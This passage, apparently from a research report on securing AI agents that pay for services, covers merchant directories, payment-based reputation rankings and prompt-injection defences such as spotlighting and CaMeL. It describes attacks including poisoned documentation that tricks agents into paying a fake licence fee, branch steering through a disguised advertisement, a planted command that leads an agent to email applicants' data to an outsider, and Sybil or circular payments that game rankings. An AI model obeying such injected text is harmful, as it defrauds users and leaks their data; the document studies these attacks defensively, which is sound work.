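In June, Visa (2026) announced an Agentic Directory of agents and merchants that it has "verified as legitimate participants in agentic commerce". In the announcement, Visa does not explain what it checks. If Visa checks a merchant's legal identity, domain and card account, the directory could answer the first two questions better than either x402 catalogue. It would still not show whether a reseller has permission to sell another company's data.

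The announcement also introduced Agent Score, which rates how easily an agent can use a merchant's website. A fraudster could build a site that agents use easily, so a high score is not evidence that the merchant is honest.

Vorniceanu says that agents on Visa's infrastructure will deal only with merchants in the directory. Visa's announcement does not mention such a rule. If it applies, a small shop outside the directory would lose customers who buy through those agents, even if it already accepts Visa cards.

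Visa is still testing much of the surrounding system. Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026) reports that more than 85 merchants, payment providers and acquirers joined a European test programme in November. They will test how to recognise and authenticate trusted agents, which protects merchants from bad buyers. Jones argues that the payment industry has put most of its effort into checking buyers and much less into checking sellers. His firm advises payment companies, so it could gain from more work on seller checks, but the programme's published aims fit his description.

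### A company's own list of approved payees

A company can also keep its own list of approved accounts and let its agents pay only those. An employee checks each seller once, for example by calling a known contact, and ordinary software compares every later payment with the list. This kind of limit stopped every redirected payment in the AP2 experiments.

The company has to approve individual merchants, because an entry for "Stripe" on the list would allow payments to any business that uses Stripe. For x402, it should record each service's domain together with its wallet. Then, if a stranger takes over a seller's lapsed domain, the payment will be rejected because the stranger's wallet doesn't match the one recorded for that domain.

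A list that pairs each seller with a wallet address also causes false alarms, because x402 allows an honest seller to change its wallet at any time. The agent would have to stop until an employee had confirmed the new address with the seller. Taking the new address from the payment request itself would defeat the purpose of the list.

A company can also apply its list of approved sellers to the search. The Bazaar lets a buyer filter results by web address or payment address, so the agent need not see unapproved sellers.

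| List | What the operator checks | Who decides | New or small sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazaar, ordinary listing | A completed payment and a description without instructions to agents | Software | Enter soon after the first payment but start with a low ranking |
| Bazaar, curated tier | The same, plus availability and a complete description | Coinbase's editors | Need a good 30-day record and the editors' approval |
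| Circle's marketplace | Sanctions lists, and whether the service is reachable | Circle's staff | Apply by form and wait for a manual review |
| Visa's directory | Whether the merchant is "legitimate", by criteria the announcement does not give | Visa | Unclear |
| Company's own list | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Receive nothing until an employee adds them |

### How TraceRank scores a service

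In *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose replacing the reviewer with a calculation called TraceRank, which treats each payment as an endorsement and gives more weight to payments from reputable addresses. They are an interested party because they work at Operator Labs, which aims to build a search service for x402.

TraceRank is meant to resist Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many independent users. Shi and Joo compare two services. A spam service promises free tokens and attracts 10,000 payments of $1 from new wallets, while a specialist service has 50 experienced customers who have paid $5,000 in total. Ranking by the number of payments or by the total amount paid puts the spam service first.

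In TraceRank, every address starts with a seed score based on outside evidence, such as its trading record or its owner's standing on a social network. An address without such evidence gets zero. The score of address i is then:

r_i = s_i + α × Σ_j (w_ji × r_j)

Here s_i is address i's own seed, r_j is the score of a payer j, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces reputation as it passes from payer to payee. The weight w_ji is payer j's share of everything address i has received. TraceRank calculates these shares by counting each payment as ln(1 + its value in dollars), reduced as the payment ages. Scores depend on one another, so the software repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

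Suppose α is 0.8, a reputable payer has a score of 10, a new wallet has a score of 0, and the service has no seed of its own. Every payment is for $1 and was made today.

| Who paid the service | Average score of the payers | Service's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new wallets | 0 | 0 |
| 1 reputable payer | 10 | 8 |
| 50 reputable payers | 10 | 8 |
| 1 reputable payer and 3 new wallets | 2.5 | 2 |

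The first row shows the formula protecting as intended, because new wallets add nothing to the score, however many there are. The next two rows show a drawback of using an average, since a service with one reputable customer scores as high as one with fifty.

For search, TraceRank multiplies this score by a measure of how well the service's description matches the query. A new service with neither a seed nor a reputable customer gets zero, even if it is exactly what the agent needs.

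### How fake payments could still distort it

The formula can be manipulated in several ways that Shi and Joo do not discuss. A rival could lower an honest service's score by paying it from new wallets. In the last row of the table, three payments of $1 cut the score from 8 to 2. The attack costs more against a service with more reputable customers, but the attacker also receives whatever the service sells.

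A fraudulent service needs only one payment from a reputable address to gain an endorsement. If nobody else has paid, a single cent has the same effect as $1, because the payer accounts for 100% of the service's payments either way. The attacker could buy a reputable wallet, pay its owner to send the money, or use false documentation to trick the owner's agent into sending it. In the last case, the stolen payment would count as an endorsement and help the attacker find more victims.

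Circular payments can increase an existing reputation. If an address has a seed of 1 and receives money only from itself, its score r satisfies r = 1 + 0.8r, so r is 5. Deleting self-payments would fix this case, but if the address and a second wallet paid only each other, the address's score would still rise to about 2.8. Ling and colleagues found that both kinds of circular payment are common on Base.

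The logarithm is supposed to limit the influence of big spenders, but it applies to each payment separately, so one payment of $100 counts as about 4.6, while a hundred payments of $1 count as about 69.

The seeds can be false too. Shi and Joo suggest using ratings from ERC-8004, an open standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and Li (2026) removed ratings that showed signs of a Sybil attack. Afterward, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no valid rating left.

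Shi and Joo report no experiments to support their claim that TraceRank finds better services. They name simpler search methods to compare it with, but leave those tests to future work.

### A test of a different payment-based ranking

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tested a ranking based on payments, though not TraceRank. They wrote the paper at Circle, which runs its own marketplace and so has an interest in the result.

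Anduin ranks services separately for each buyer. It starts with the providers the buyer already pays, finds other customers of those providers, and looks at what else these customers buy. To appear in the ranking, an attacker has to pay the buyer's existing providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a fraudulent service's score cannot exceed the amount the attacker spends with those providers, however many wallets the attacker creates.

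The researchers tested Anduin on x402 payments from 2026, using 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. The best version's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose in 22.8% of cases. Counting shared customers did about as well, at 23.2%, but was much easier to manipulate. Taking first place for all 813 buyers would cost an attacker $358 under the simple count and $8,259 under Anduin, or about 20% of what these buyers had spent in total.

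An attacker could be more selective. Reaching the top of the largest buyer's ranking would cost about $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

The test measured whether Anduin predicts a buyer's next choice, not whether the provider was honest. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the fraudulent service, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. Poisoned documentation breaks this assumption as soon as it tricks one honest customer's agent into paying.

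### Curated lists and open search

Jones argues for curation by pointing to Amazon, eBay and Airbnb, which check sellers' identities and keep monitoring them. The fake Russell & Bromley shops had passed no such check and only needed to appear in a web index. Jones considers existing platforms the most practical defence for now. PayPal, for example, automatically enrolled millions of its merchants for sales through AI services, treating membership as a sign of legitimacy. But PayPal membership is weak evidence of legitimacy, for the same reasons that a PayPal link is.

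A curated list also gives its operator power over who can trade. Circle admits only services that accept its own stablecoin, and Coinbase's editors consider how well a service fits their catalogue. Ramji and colleagues add that human reviewers cannot keep up as the number of services grows. Approval can also become outdated, for instance when a seller's domain gets a new owner.

Open search lets a new seller compete almost immediately, and an agent can find a specialist service that no editor has considered. The Bazaar has more than 23,000 listings and Circle has 600, but the difference in choice may be smaller than that because many of the Bazaar's listings come from the same few sellers or no longer work.

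Rankings based on payment history do not help a buyer who has never paid anyone, so a curated list is still necessary. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start from a list of approved services.

A company can combine the two approaches by letting its agent search openly while restricting its wallet to approved sellers. When the agent finds a promising new service, an employee checks it before the first payment. This check makes sense for a $500 subscription, but the employee's time would cost far more than a single five-cent forecast. For such small purchases, the company might reasonably let the agent pay unverified sellers from a separate wallet that holds only a few dollars.

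## Spending limits, approval and keeping web text away from the wallet

A company that lets its agent pay unverified sellers has to limit the damage when one of them is a fraud. It can choose a model that resists manipulation, build the agent so that web text cannot control the payment tool, cap the agent's spending, or have a person approve payments.

### Training a model to resist injected commands

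Developers train a model against prompt injection by giving it tasks in which a web page, email or file contains a planted command, and teaching it to prefer answers that finish the user's task over answers that obey the command. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

Another model can write the planted commands. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains by self-play, in which attacker and target improve by competing with each other. The attacker still succeeds some of the time against every model it trains with, and up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models. This suggests that newer models have become harder to attack but are not immune.

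An older approach, spotlighting, needs no new training. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, altered outside text so that the model could tell it apart from its instructions. The Microsoft team tried three versions:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the outside text and tells the model to obey nothing between them.
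- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read without a decoder.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each containing a command to reply with a single keyword. Without protection, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed about half or more of the commands. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summaries, and encoding cut it to zero. The researchers advised against delimiting because the other two methods work better and are also easy to apply. They also warned that an attacker who learned the system's instructions could get around delimiting by inserting the same symbols. Encoding made GPT-3.5 worse at its ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

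These were simple attacks on models that are now very old. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's engineers concluded that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model. They expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

Developers can also filter text before it reaches the model, but a strict filter may block harmless text. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The new attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% of banking cases.

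All these methods defend against commands, but the fake licence fee relies on a false claim. Marking would show that the fee came from a web page, but agents normally get prices from web pages.

### Success rates depend on the number of attempts

In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts), and every model failed at least once.

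Anthropic publishes rates for repeated attempts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat took figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Trajectory Labs ran a more recent test in July for Anthropic, which published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused harm such as financial fraud or stolen passwords.

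| Test | Model and set-up | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest rate) | Part of 272,000 | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest rate) | Part of 272,000 | 8.5% |
| System card | Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| System card | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| System card | The same | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
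| System card | The same, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Trajectory Labs | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with an automatic check on actions | 720 | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol with an automatic check on actions | 720 | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 720 | 19.03% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 show why a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 tries, so the attempts are not independent and some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time.

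Recent Claude models did well in the July test, but Anthropic, which sells them, paid for the test. Without the automatic check, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to each new target, which a determined attacker might do. Even with zero successes in 72 scenarios, about 4% of such scenarios could be vulnerable.

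Both companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists injections significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

An attacker who puts a poisoned page on the open web gets one attempt for every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.09% of them paid, the attacker would collect nine fees. The attacker could also learn from the payments which wording works.

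The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves the agent to decide. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. An agent that has to find its own software library and decide whether to pay for it is closer to the first case.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the page

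A different approach is to design the agent on the assumption that some web text will fool the model. The programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 that an agent should use two models, one to plan and one to read untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea and adds rules about where data may go. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program that contains every action the agent may take.
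2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a web page, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the planning model does not see its answer.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks the developer's rules before every tool call.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter tags each value with both its sources and the people or programs allowed to read it.

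Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy a forecast from the company's usual weather service. The planning model writes a program that takes the payee from the supplier list, reads the price on the service's website, pays, and downloads the forecast. The developer has added a rule that payees may come only from that list. An attacker then changes the website.

| What the attacker puts on the page | What happens |
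|---|---|
| A command to make a second payment | Nothing, because the program has no step for it |
| A new account for payments | The program does not use it, and the rule would reject it as a payee |
| A price of $400 in place of one cent | The program uses the false price, unless another rule limits the amount |

The rule about payees is as important as the separate models. If the planning model had written a program that copied the payee from the page, the attacker's account could have entered the payment without any change to the plan. The rule would have blocked that payment because the interpreter would have recorded that the account came from a website.

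The rule works less well when the employee doesn't name a supplier. If the agent has to find a weather service on the web, the payee also comes from the web, so the rule blocks every new seller. The developer can then loosen the rule or have the agent ask a person.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL's developers first tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections while completing about as many tasks as before.

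Later tests found a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (June 2026) compared CaMeL with the paper's own rival design, also called SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, and they had an interest in their own design doing better.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. CaMeL can follow only the paths in that program, so it can't add a step when it discovers something unexpected, as an ordinary agent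 can.

The measured benefit was small for strong models. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may be due to the benchmark's weaker attacks, since stronger ones have succeeded against every leading model in large competitions. A developer who uses CaMeL with a strong model therefore gives up some completed tasks for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

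The same researchers found a gap in CaMeL's protection when one agent instructs another. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A command planted in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. In a payment system, a research agent could pass a poisoned page to a payment agent in the same way.

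The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. No attack on it succeeded in the AgentDojo test, whereas 0.2% of attacks succeeded against individually protected agents. The extension lowered completion on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points. Its interpreter can still fail to track where a value came from, for example when the value depends indirectly on untrusted data.

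In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent cannot see the screen while it plans, so its program must cover many possible situations. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the separation.

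An attacker can exploit those branches without changing the plan, by making a page look as though a particular branch applies. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A program with a branch for buying a licence when one is required would be vulnerable to the false claim on the fake Python page.

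Neither Peters-Gill and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues used rules about where data may go, so their results show how well a fixed plan works but not how much a rule about payees would add.

### Caps per payment and total budgets

A spending limit applies whether or not the agent was deceived, so it also works against false claims and branch steering. A per-payment cap rejects any payment above a set amount. A total budget rejects any payment that would take spending for a day, a task or some other period over a set amount.

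Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a total budget in AgentCore payments, its payment service for agents, which became generally available in August 2026. AWS's *Create a payment session* shows how developers open a session with a budget and an expiry time, for example $100 and 60 minutes. Once the agent reaches either limit, the service denies further payments in that session. *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that the service makes this check outside the model and before it signs a payment, so prompt injection cannot raise the budget. If signing fails, the amount goes back into the budget.

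These session limits do not cap individual payments. An agent with a $100 session could pay $100 to one hostile seller, even though AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes typical payments as often under $1. By default, the x402 client caps each payment at $1 but does not cap the total. A developer would need both limits to stop a single large charge as well as a long series of small ones.

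A session budget also applies only to a single session. If a program opened a new session with a $100 budget every hour, its agent could spend $2,400 a day without exceeding any limit. The budget is optional, so a developer can open a session with only an expiry time.

AWS offers coding agents a tool that creates these sessions for the developer, which is convenient during setup. But an agent that reads web pages should not have permission to create sessions, because an attacker who manipulated it could make it open a new one whenever the budget ran out. AWS recommends starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable.

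Spending is harder to track against a limit when prices vary. According to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), AgentCore payments supports an x402 option called "upto" for sellers whose price depends on use. A cautious approach would be to count the maximum the agent has authorised as spent until the seller reports the final charge.

A limit protects only the payment method it covers. AgentCore payments handles requests under x402 and MPP, so its budget, like the x402 client's cap, would not have applied to the fake licence fee. An agent with a card saved in its browser could have paid the fee without it counting against the budget. The user would need a separate limit on the card, or a single limit across every account the agent can use.

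### What the person approving a payment needs to see

Approval by a person can catch a fraud that fits within every limit, provided the approval request states the payee, the amount, the reason for the payment and where the request for payment came from. Two versions of an approval request for the fake licence fee illustrate this.

| Item | Uninformative request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Stripe | An account you have never paid, through a Stripe link |
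| Amount | $3 | $3, in addition to $0.40 already spent today |
| Reason | API licence | A licence to fix an error that has not occurred in your project |
| Source | Not shown | A documentation page found by web search, not your own request |

Ordinary software should fill in the payee, amount and source in the approval request from its own records. If the model writes them, an attacker who has manipulated it may also control what the person sees. A design like CaMeL already records where each value came from, so it could supply the source automatically. The reason for the payment is harder to protect because usually only the model can provide it.

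Even with a good approval request, a programmer who believes the library is real could easily approve a $3 licence, since the attacker wrote the visible page to persuade people too. The line about the source would give the programmer the best reason to stop, but only if they read it.

### Approval fatigue

People read approval requests less carefully when they see many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

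Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Each tester received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding task. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own money. The experiment covered commands rather than payments, but people could easily approve a payment request just as quickly if it appears after dozens of routine ones.

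Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may examine plans more closely because plans come up less often and matter more. They may also reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature.

These figures support asking people to approve payments only rarely. An agent that buys five-cent forecasts could ask only before the first payment to a new seller and when the price rises sharply. This resembles level 1 on Mao and colleagues' scale, where people decide only on the exceptions.

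An automatic check could review the payments that no person sees, but it would not catch every fraudulent one. Claude Code's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Nobody has published a comparable test with fraudulent payments.

### A $3 licence fee against each defence

The fake licence fee from the Python documentation shows how the four defences differ. Suppose an agent with $200 in its wallet can pay the $3 fee, and the attacker repeats the demand as often as possible, for example by inventing a new error after each payment. The limits in the table are illustrative, not recommendations or any company's defaults.

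| Defence | First $3 fee | Most the attacker can collect in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant model only | Depends on the model | $198 |
| Fixed plan without a purchase | Blocked | $0 |
| Fixed plan that allows one licence purchase, with no rule about payees | Paid if the agent believes the claim | $3 |
| $1 cap per payment | Blocked | $0 |
| $5 cap per payment | Paid | $198 |
| $5 cap per payment and $20 daily budget | Paid | $18 |
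| Approved payees only | Blocked | $0 |
| Human approval of every new payee | Depends on the person | $198 if the person approves the payee once |

Most models in Zscaler's test did not pay the fee, but even one of those might pay after a hundred visits to similar pages. If it does, nothing else in that row prevents the next payment.

The fixed plan works well here because the user asked only for help with code. There would be no reason for the plan to include a payment, and the attacker could not add one. If the user had allowed the agent to buy any licence it needed, the plan would probably include a purchase, and the attacker would only have to make a licence seem necessary.

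With a $5 cap on each payment and a $20 daily budget, the agent can pay the $3 fee six times, for a total of $18. The software rejects a seventh payment because it would bring the total to $21. The $5 cap does not reduce this loss, but it would block a single $20 payment, which the daily budget alone would allow. The attacker could still collect $20 in four payments of $5, though each extra payment is another chance for someone to notice.

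A single daily budget also works if the payments go to several sites. An attacker with ten sites, like the operator of the fake Python documentation, could ask for $3 on each and stay within a per-seller limit, but the daily budget would stop the agent after six fees.

A list of approved payees stops the first fee at any price, as long as it names individual sellers and not just Stripe.

Each setting that blocks the first fee would also block a legitimate $3 licence. With a $1 cap, someone would have to raise the limit or buy the licence by hand. If the agent can pay only approved payees, someone would have to check the seller and add it to the list. The fixed plan would finish without the purchase, and the user would have to send a new request that allows it. These restrictions would hardly affect a company whose agents seldom buy anything above a dollar, but a company whose agents often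 need new suppliers might prefer to accept the risk of losing $18.
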